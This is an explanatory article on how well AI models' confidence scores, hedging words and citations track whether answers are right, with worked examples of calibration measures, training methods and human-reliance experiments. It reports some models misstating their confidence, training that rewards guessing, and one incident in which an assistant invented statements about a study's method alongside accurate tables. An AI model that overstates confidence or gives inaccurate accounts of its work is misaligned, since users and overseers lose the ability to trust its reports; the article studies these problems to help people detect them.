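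To check where the final rating comes from, the researchers blocked the model's access to parts of the text while it produced the rating. Blocking the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an unrelated token did. The model apparently forms a self-assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

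This assessment draws on more than token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and activity at the line break explained a further 38%. Even with this extra information, the rating ranked a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the average token probability.

Miao and Ungar studied three smaller model families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and asked how stated confidence relates to accuracy. They had each model attempt every question 50 times to find its real success rate. They then looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked this rate, and another that tracked the confidence it stated. (A direction here is a weighted combination of the thousands of numbers that make up the activity.)

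Both directions existed but were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04. So the models contained usable information about their chances of success, but the confidence they stated barely reflected it. When the researchers read the accuracy signal in Mistral-7B and adjusted the model's activity to make the stated number match, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35 points to 3.

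Perpendicular directions do not prove that the two signals are independent, because the model could represent each signal in several ways. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found them about as far apart as random sets.

Miao and Ungar also found that when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the confidence and accuracy directions opposed each other, with a similarity of −0.63 at one layer. They conclude that reasoning contaminates the rating. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore could not have caused the effect, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

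The two studies do not directly conflict, although one describes "sophisticated self-evaluation" and the other a "readout failure", because they examined different ratings. Kumaran and colleagues asked the model to rate an answer it had already given, while Miao and Ungar asked for a forecast before the model had tried the problem. A model can also store an assessment and retrieve it reliably even if the assessment is a poor guide to accuracy.

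There would be a real conflict if the two directions were just as unrelated after the answer. The stored assessment would then contain little of the information about correctness found in the model's activity. Both teams used a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so measuring both directions in that model at the line break would be a good test.

Developers can change a model's confidence score with little effect on its accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to state better-calibrated confidence. The training mainly changed the late stage of computation that turns internal activity into a number, and accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%.

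### Confidence in words

Many answers express confidence in words such as "probably" or "I think" instead of a number. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that scores based on such wording outperformed both stated numbers and token probabilities. But a reader has to know how the particular model uses these words.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use words such as "perhaps" consistently. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people, but this would matter less if the word always reflected the same level of confidence. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled further answers and calculated the share that did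 not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these shares over all the sentences containing a given phrase.

As an invented example, suppose the average for "I think" is 0.85 on science questions. If the phrase has a stable meaning, 0.85 should also be a good estimate for sentences with "I think" on other subjects. For GPT-5, such estimates were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases also differed little in the confidence behind them.

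Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across subjects, but largely because sentences with no hedge ranked as the most confident. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether the model hedged than from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly". The models were prompted to hedge when uncertain, so hedges in everyday answers may follow a different pattern.

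Readers add further error because they disagree about what the words mean. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of likelihood and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but usually gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The human average combines answers from some people who take "possible" to mean a chance close to zero and others who take it to mean a chance close to 50%.

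Hesitant language in a reasoning trace is also weak evidence that the model is uncertain. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared two small models with versions trained on long reasoning traces. The retrained versions questioned and corrected themselves more. On graduate-level questions, the training lowered the Llama model's score for how decisive its text sounded from 0.80 to 0.46, while two measures of its internal confidence rose slightly.

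### Faithful scores and accurate scores

A confidence score is *accurate* if it matches how often the answers are right, and *faithful* if it reflects the model's own uncertainty. Suppose an assistant answers 100 local-history questions, shows "60%" beside every answer, and gets 60 right. The score is accurate on average, but it isn't faithful, because it stays the same whether ten runs of a question all give the same year or ten different ones.

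Suppose another assistant shows "95%" beside answers that it repeats in 95% of runs, but only 60% of those answers are right. The score faithfully reflects the assistant's consistency but greatly overstates its accuracy. A separate checking model can also produce an accurate score, but that score doesn't reflect the first model's uncertainty unless the checker has some measure of it.

Researchers measure faithfulness by comparing expressed confidence, *D*, with internal confidence, *C*. Gani and colleagues use *F* = 1 − |*D* − *C*|, so a perfect match scores 1. In the bridge example, the stated confidence (*D*) is 0.90 and the agreement (*C*) is 0.60, so *F* is 0.70.

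Averaging *F* over many answers can give a misleadingly high score to a model that is nearly always confident and always sounds confident. A common measure therefore gives equal weight to each level of internal confidence. A model scores 0.5 on this measure if its wording is unrelated to its internal confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the best current models score 0.5 to 0.7.

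All these figures depend on how the researcher measures internal confidence. If the bridge example used the token probability of 0.76 instead of agreement, the same "90%" would score 0.86. Gani and colleagues found the same problem in real reasoning traces. The text's decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with one based on repeated sampling. They suggest that models may have no single internal level of confidence to report. Anyone who calls a score faithful therefore needs to say which measure it is faithful to.

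A score that accurately reported how often the AI's answers agree would be useful to the librarian. A score of 60% beside "1931" would mean that about four in ten visitors who asked the same question would get a different year. The plaque writer would learn less from it, because the answers that agree could all repeat the same mistake.

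## Checking a confidence score against results

If a "90% confident" label is accurate, about 90% of the answers with that label should be right. Anyone who already knows the correct answers to enough questions can check this by counting. The librarian can do this without knowing how the product calculates its score.

### A test with 100 answers

The librarian collects 100 local-history questions that the archive can settle, preferably ones that visitors have asked. The assistant answers each one, and the librarian records the answer and the confidence shown beside it. A colleague marks the answers without seeing the confidence. The librarian then groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average with the share that proved right. Here are some invented results:

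| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 44 | 88% | 7 points too high |
| 85% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 15 points too high |
| 65% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 25 points too high |
| 35% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 5 points too low |

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 7 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.1 × 5, or 12 points, which researchers write as 0.12. A perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of 0.

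ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. This assistant's average confidence was 81% and it got 70% right, so it was overconfident by 11 points overall. The ECE is one point higher because the underconfident group's gap adds to the total instead of offsetting the others.

Small samples also inflate ECE. A group of ten or twenty answers will rarely match its expected accuracy exactly, so even a perfectly calibrated assistant with these confidence levels would score about 0.05 on 100 questions. The librarian could not conclude much from an ECE of 0.06. But if an assistant's confidence scores imply 81 correct answers and it gets 70, it is very unlikely to be well calibrated.

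### A calibrated score that helps nobody

Suppose a second assistant also gets 70 of the 100 questions right and shows "70%" beside every answer. Its ECE is 0, but the score is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a ranking measure that reveals the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

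The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between each answer's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer stated at 95% has a squared difference of 0.90, compared with 0.12 for a wrong answer stated at 35%.

| Measure | First assistant | Always "70%" |
|---|---|---|
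| ECE (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.187 | 0.210 |

The assistant with the useless score does better only on ECE. With the first assistant, the librarian could rely on the answers marked 95% and be right 88% of the time. The librarian could also correct its overconfidence by reading "95%" as 88% and "85%" as 70%, then checking the new labels on fresh questions. Relabelling would not fix the other assistant's score, which is the same for every answer and so cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

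### Eighty models on one test

Some real models give nearly constant confidence scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, a study led from the University of Sydney, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. It took three scores from each response: the average token probability, a confidence number the model stated, and another model's rating of how confident the wording sounded.

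The lead of wording over the next-best method averaged roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC, but the results for individual models make it look less general:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, wording | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 0.782 | 0.298 | 0.513 | 0.754 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
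| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 84.6% | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91.5% | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.578 | 0.601 |

For a tiny model such as Gemma 3 1B, the wording was far more informative than the number. For the stronger models in the table, the wording was about as informative as the number, or less so. The study suggests one reason is that small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge model scored those garbled responses, many of which were wrong, as unconfident.

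Among real models, Phi-4-reasoning resembles the assistant that always says "70%". Its stated numbers had a lower ECE than GPT-4.1's but were much worse at picking out its mistakes. Across the 80 models, ECE and AUROC were nearly uncorrelated for scores based on wording, so if a product advertises only one, users can't infer the other from it.

The models' confidence scores ranked answers over 10% better in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Repeated sampling also worked better than using the model's stated confidence. For Qwen3-32B, checking an answer against ten more attempts lowered the ECE from 0.228 to 0.082 and raised the AUROC from 0.689 to 0.817.

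The team discarded 17% of responses on average because its software could not extract an answer or a confidence from them. The results therefore cover only responses that followed instructions well enough for the software to read both.

### The same answers, measured differently

Comparisons between stated numbers and token probabilities also depend on the context in which the tester reads the token probability. Kim and Kang measured how much this context matters. In one context, only the question came before the answer. In another, the answer followed the full original prompt for a best guess and a probability.

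With the bare question, the ECEs of the two kinds of score differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the full prompt changed none of the answers, but it shifted that difference by 0.287, about as much as the difference itself. For AUROC, the original difference was 0.145, and the switch shifted it by 0.189. The token probabilities' average AUROC rose from 0.568, well below the stated numbers' 0.702, to 0.757, somewhat above it.

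The average token probability also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so the same answers looked underconfident in one context and overconfident in the other. Most of the shift came from changing the instruction. Switching to the full prompt from one that asked only for a short guess changed the ECE difference by just 0.113. The choice of ECE formula, which researchers often debate, changed it by at most 0.027.

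These were open models with up to 9 billion parameters, though the shift also appeared in four larger ones. A claim that one kind of score beats the other means little without the prompt used to test it. The 80-model study, for example, prompted models for an explanation, an answer and a confidence number, and averaged token probabilities over the whole response. Its ranking of the three methods might not hold for a product that uses a different prompt.

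### Calibration of frontier models in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Some were puzzles or precise calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and giving 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and about 0.12 at the two higher ones.

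A model that gets most questions right can easily beat the 25% baseline. A fairer comparison is a model with the same accuracy that always states that accuracy as its confidence. If the accuracy is *a*, this model's Brier score is *a*(1 − *a*). Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, so always stating 83% would have scored 0.143, and its actual confidence improved on that by 0.04. A human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, compared with 0.208 for a constant confidence. The volunteer had a much better sense than Gemini of which answers were wrong, though one volunteer proves little about people in general.

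Three newer models did well at a different task, labeling texts, in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). Across 15 sets of texts, the median ECE was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 general-purpose models all had medians above 0.157.

The results are more mixed when a model has to find its own evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a company paper, reports a test in which models answered 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90% confidence or higher. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence nearly matched its accuracy in that range, averaging 94.5%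 with 94.8% of answers right. But the 20 answers it rated in the 80s averaged 86.2% confidence, and only 65% were right.

Sánchez's grading software marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", which exaggerates the overconfidence. The test also had few questions. Still, a score that puts every answer in the top band gives users almost no help in choosing which ones to check, however the answers are graded.

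Calibration errors are largest on hard questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers 2,500 expert-level questions and reports root-mean-square calibration error. This measure gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with ECE. When the test came out, models typically got under 10% right, with calibration errors above 80 points. By late 2026, the most accurate entry got 54.8% right with an error of 39 points, and the runner-up got 46.5% right with an error of 20 points.

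Differences in question difficulty explain some of the variation among these studies. A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.05 on questions it gets right 90% of the time, and 0.50 on questions it gets right 45% of the time. A low ECE on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a model reports lower confidence on questions it is likely to get wrong.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

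Much of the training of reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, so guessing earns more on average than admitting ignorance. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this incentive a key limitation of such training. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence earns the same 0 as one given with 30%.

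Benchmarks that rank models by accuracy create the same incentive for developers. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, a guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − (1 − *q*) points on average, which is positive only when *q* is above one half. Such penalties can change which model ranks first. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the company's AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge in spring 2026, at 57%. On the test's overall index, which penalizes wrong answers, it came third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

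### Whether reasoning training harms calibration

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B with a right-or-wrong reward and tracked it on problems from a mathematics competition. The training improved the model's reasoning, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfident groups rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

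Other studies find that reasoning improves calibration. In the 80-model study, models with a reasoning mode had clearly lower ECE on average. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that ordinary models also became better calibrated, without extra training, when the prompt included three examples of slow thinking.

Part of this apparent benefit is arithmetic. When a model is almost always confident, its ECE falls as its accuracy rises, even if its confidence never changes. In the 80-model study, the small model Phi-4-mini had an accuracy of 46% and an ECE of 0.458, while its reasoning version had an accuracy of 80% and an ECE of 0.149. If both were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 92% and 95%, so the reasoning version's lower ECE came from its higher accuracy.

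That explanation is incomplete, because Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode was among the best calibrated of the 80 models, with an accuracy of only 67%. The findings are consistent if writing out the reasoning helps a model judge its answer, while a right-or-wrong reward pushes its confidence up regardless. Ma and colleagues tested the reward on a model that was not using its thinking mode, so they separated the reward's harm from any benefit of written reasoning. But they tested only one small model on one kind of problem, and nobody outside the large companies can repeat the before-and-after comparison on a frontier model.

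### Why the Brier score favours an honest probability

A reward can include the stated confidence instead of ignoring it. Suppose an answer has a true chance *q* of being right, and the model states *p*. With probability *q* the Brier penalty is (1 − *p*)², and otherwise it is *p*². The expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The model's stated confidence affects only the term (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. So the best policy is to state the true chance. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

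Squaring the distance between the stated probability and the outcome keeps the Brier score from rewarding exaggeration. If the penalty were the unsquared distance, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

To use this in training, the trainer only has to mark each answer right or wrong, without knowing *q*. Over many answers, the penalty moves the stated numbers towards the true rates.

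### Training with the Brier score

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule directly to the confidence a model writes. After the model answers a question, the software reads the probability the model gives to each possible confidence score from 0 to 100. It calculates the Brier penalty for each score, averages the penalties weighted by those probabilities, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that average.

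They trained three small models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and tested them on that set and four others. These are the ECEs, with the four unseen sets averaged:

| Model | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Unseen sets before | Unseen sets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

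The training helped in every column, but much less on unfamiliar questions. In some cases the improvement barely transferred at all, which the averages don't show. On school mathematics problems, for example, Qwen's ECE only went from 0.131 to 0.130.

The Brier penalty can also be part of the reward when a model is trained to reason. A method called RLCR subtracts the penalty from the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability *q* of being correct and the model reports confidence *q*, the average reward is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*), or *q*². The model still gets more reward for being right more often, but a guess with a 20% chance of being correct averages 0.04 if the model reports 20% confidence and −0.6 if it reports 100%.

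In Ma and colleagues' comparison, RLCR improved calibration but lowered accuracy somewhat. Their explanation is that when a model is overconfident, changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise its confidence, while the calibration penalty pushes confidence down. Their own method rewards the reasoning for correctness and separately rewards the confidence number for calibration. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of ordinary right-or-wrong training and cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

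Researchers are still working on the trade-off. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the Brier score with confidence that the model expresses both during its reasoning and at the end. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes the problem to the written number, which in practice takes only a handful of values, and instead trains a separate readout from the model. It reports improvements in both accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code.

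The confidence training in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* barely changed accuracy, but most of the remaining errors had low confidence scores, which may be a more useful result for readers.

### What a good average leaves open

Calibrating a confidence score doesn't show which individual answers are wrong. In the librarian's test, 6 of the 50 answers marked 95% were wrong, and they looked exactly like the other 44. Relabelling all 50 as 88% would make the score match the results, but the librarian still couldn't tell which six were wrong. The plaque writer would still have to look up the one date to be carved.

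A confidence score can also be accurate overall but wrong for particular subjects. Suppose an assistant shows "80%" beside 100 answers, half about national history and half about local history. It gets 47 of the national questions and 33 of the local ones right, for a total of 80. Its ECE is 0, yet the score is 14 points too low for national history and 14 points too high for local history. Testing each subject separately would reveal these errors, but the tester would have to think of dividing the questions that way.

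Real systems vary at least this much. In the text-labelling study, a specialized system called Jev had a median ECE of 0.157 over the 15 tasks, but 0.538 on labelling empathy. Someone who chose Jev for that task because of its median would have had confidence scores that were off by more than 50 percentage points on average. Calibration can also change over time, so a test of last year's model, or of the same model under last year's instructions, may not apply to the current product.

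Long reports need a separate test for each kind of claim. If a report has 30 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A single "95%" at the top could refer to the typical claim or to the main conclusion, but it would greatly overstate the chance that the whole report is right.

An AI's output can be accurate in some parts and invented in others. Sánchez used Claude Fable 5 as an assistant while preparing the paper on financial documents. The model produced tables that matched the result files, but it also made up three statements about how the study worked, in the same tone. This is a single incident, but checking the tables more carefully would not have uncovered the invented statements. Sánchez found them by questioning inconsistencies in the model's account and going back to the source documents.

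## Measuring whether displays help people tell right answers from wrong ones

The librarian can open links and count right answers without involving visitors. Those tests show whether a display is accurate, but not whether people who see it make fewer mistakes. Testing that requires an experiment with people, and the result depends heavily on what the experimenter records.

### Why trust is the wrong thing to measure

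Many studies ask people how much they trust an answer. More trust is good if the answer is right and bad if it is wrong, so average trust across right and wrong answers can't show whether a display helped. Trust ratings may also not reflect how good an explanation is. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people rated answers as equally trustworthy whether the explanations they saw were genuine or unfaithful.

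A better experiment uses answers that the experimenter already knows to be right or wrong, and records two rates:

- how often people accept the right answers;
- how often people accept the wrong ones, which researchers call *overreliance*.

A display helps people judge answers if it widens the gap between these rates. Suppose the librarian shows volunteers 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones with each of three displays. (The results are invented.)

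| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50 |
| Written explanation | 85 | 65 |
| Quoted passage from a source | 75 | 35 |

The written explanation raised volunteers' acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 15 percentage points, so it didn't help them tell the two apart. They judged 60% of answers correctly with the explanation, the same as with no display, and 70% with the quoted passage. A trust survey would probably still favour the explanation, because volunteers accepted the most answers with it.

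The share of correct judgments can mislead too, because it depends on how often the assistant is right. If 90% of its answers were right, volunteers would judge 80% of them correctly with the explanation and only 74% with the passage. The explanation would look better even though volunteers accepted 65 of every 100 wrong answers with it, compared with 35 with the passage. Reporting separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers avoids this problem. However, people may become less careful when errors are rare, and experiments usually include far more errors than a good assistant makes.

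### Citations and ratings of trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some saw valid citations, which came from a web search for the finished answer, so they were post-hoc justifications. Others saw citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

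Answers without citations averaged 7.73. Those with one citation averaged 8.10 and those with five averaged 8.17, a difference small enough to be chance.

The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that trust rose "even when the citations were random". In the paper's regression, having citations adds 0.39 points and random citations subtract 0.27, so trust is 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. The paper doesn't test that difference. Judging from the group sizes, its standard error is about 0.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the regression treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

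The paper directly compares random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations participants had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55 out of 10, slightly below trust in answers with no citations, and this difference wasn't significant either. Valid citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, while random ones raised it by less and possibly not at all. The study didn't record which answers were right, so it can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake.

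Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. That figure is generous, because a check only required hovering over a citation until its web address appeared. Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have checked answers they already doubted. Those who checked a random citation did not rate later answers lower.

Interviews suggest why so few people open the cited pages. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser (*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, 2026). When an answer seemed plausible, most took the presence of citations as enough evidence. One said that opening the page wasn't worth the time if the answer already contained the information.

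Another participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged one citation reliable because it came from a National Health Service trust. The interviewer then asked what the site was about. The site offered training in talking to people in distress, and "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. The participant only then began to wonder whether the answer was true.

The participants were mostly young students at one university, and the team didn't measure how common the behaviour was. But the participant noticed the problem with the thyme citation only because someone asked, even though the easiest check, whether the page was on topic, would have caught it.

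### How often people open a source

People behave differently when researchers are watching, so records of ordinary browsing are a useful comparison. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

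The 1% is approximate because the Pew Research Center team counted only clicks on the first three cited links and collected the result pages up to six weeks after the searches. The data also don't establish that overviews caused the drop in clicks, because the searches that trigger them may need fewer clicks anyway. The drop remained after the team allowed for the length and form of the query, but other differences could explain it.

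*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) addresses that objection with a randomized experiment. 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension hid AI Overviews for one group and moved the other results up to fill the space. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third, which the researchers treat as exploratory, used Google's conversational AI Mode.

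On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary results per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when they could see it, a fall of 38%. On other searches the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. People were about as satisfied with their searches either way. A June 2026 revision of the paper puts the fall at 39.8%, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*.

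The links inside the overviews did little to make up for this. In the online magazine *ProMarket*, Agarwal and Sen say that citations in AI Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks.

Neither study measured whether people ended up with wrong answers. Someone looking up a football score may have no reason to open a cited page. But a citation can correct a mistake only for people who open the page, unless its title or address reveals the mistake. In their audit of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of claims. If people open a cited page in one visit out of a hundred, almost nobody will discover an unsupported claim by reading the source.

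### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The 308 participants, all US adults, each got eight factual questions along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The study counted an answer as accepted if the participant submitted the same one.

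| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw neither display, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's errors tended to match what people already believed. The acceptance rates would be different for other questions, so the changes between rows matter more than the rates themselves.

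Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points, though that rise could be due to chance. People accepted almost as many wrong answers with both an explanation and sources as they did with neither, so a persuasive explanation may cancel much of the benefit of a source.

A study that recorded only participants' ratings would have ranked explanations well above sources, although explanations led people to accept more wrong answers and sources led them to accept fewer. Participants rated how well Theta justified its answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Wrong answers averaged 2.8 with neither display, 3.9 with sources and 5.5 with an explanation. Right answers with an explanation also averaged 5.5.

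Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only 26% of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still submitted its answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people who had sources but didn't click. The sources were mostly accurate and relevant, so such a small difference is discouraging. Even that difference may be partly because more careful people were more likely to click.

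People clicked on sources far more often in this experiment than in the Pew data, where the figure was 1%. The settings differ in many ways, but sources probably prevent fewer errors in everyday searches than they did here.

Contradictions in the explanations did help people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

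None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves. This resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, in which highlights that look worse on wrong answers improve people's decisions whether or not the highlights are faithful. The evidence is limited because the researchers didn't add the contradictions themselves. All three appeared with particular questions, and the answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt anyway. A contradiction in a long technical answer would also be much harder to spot than one between two population figures.

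### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues tested displays on people who had no practical way to check the answers. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants said whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

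About 25 people saw each of five displays:

- the answer alone;
- the full reasoning trace;
- a summary of the trace, written by another model;
- a one-sided explanation, for which a model received the question and answer and had to argue that the answer was correct;
- a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

The paper reports these acceptance rates:

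| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Another of the paper's tables gives precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted), which provide a second way to calculate the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were right, this share is recall × (1 − precision)/precision. In the order above, the results are 53%, 55%, 52%, 58% and 47%. The two sets of rates differ by at most about one percentage point, which doesn't affect the conclusions.

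The results are weaker than the abstract's claim that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness". Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. People who saw traces judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw two-sided explanations. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, and no other display raised it by more than a point or so.

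The paper's own measure of *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. False trust was highest when people saw the answer alone (47.3%). It was 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations.

Two-sided explanations are still the most promising display in the table, because only they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few points. But each rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so the difference between two rates has a margin of error of about 14 points. A fall of 7 points could easily be chance, and the 15-point rise for traces is borderline. The results section includes no significance tests.

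A larger experiment could settle this. Suppose the librarian wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 55% to 45%. The librarian would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.1², or 392, judgments for each display. If each person sees four wrong answers, each display needs 98 people instead of 25. It would need more people if some accept nearly everything and others almost nothing, because each person's four judgments would then add less information.

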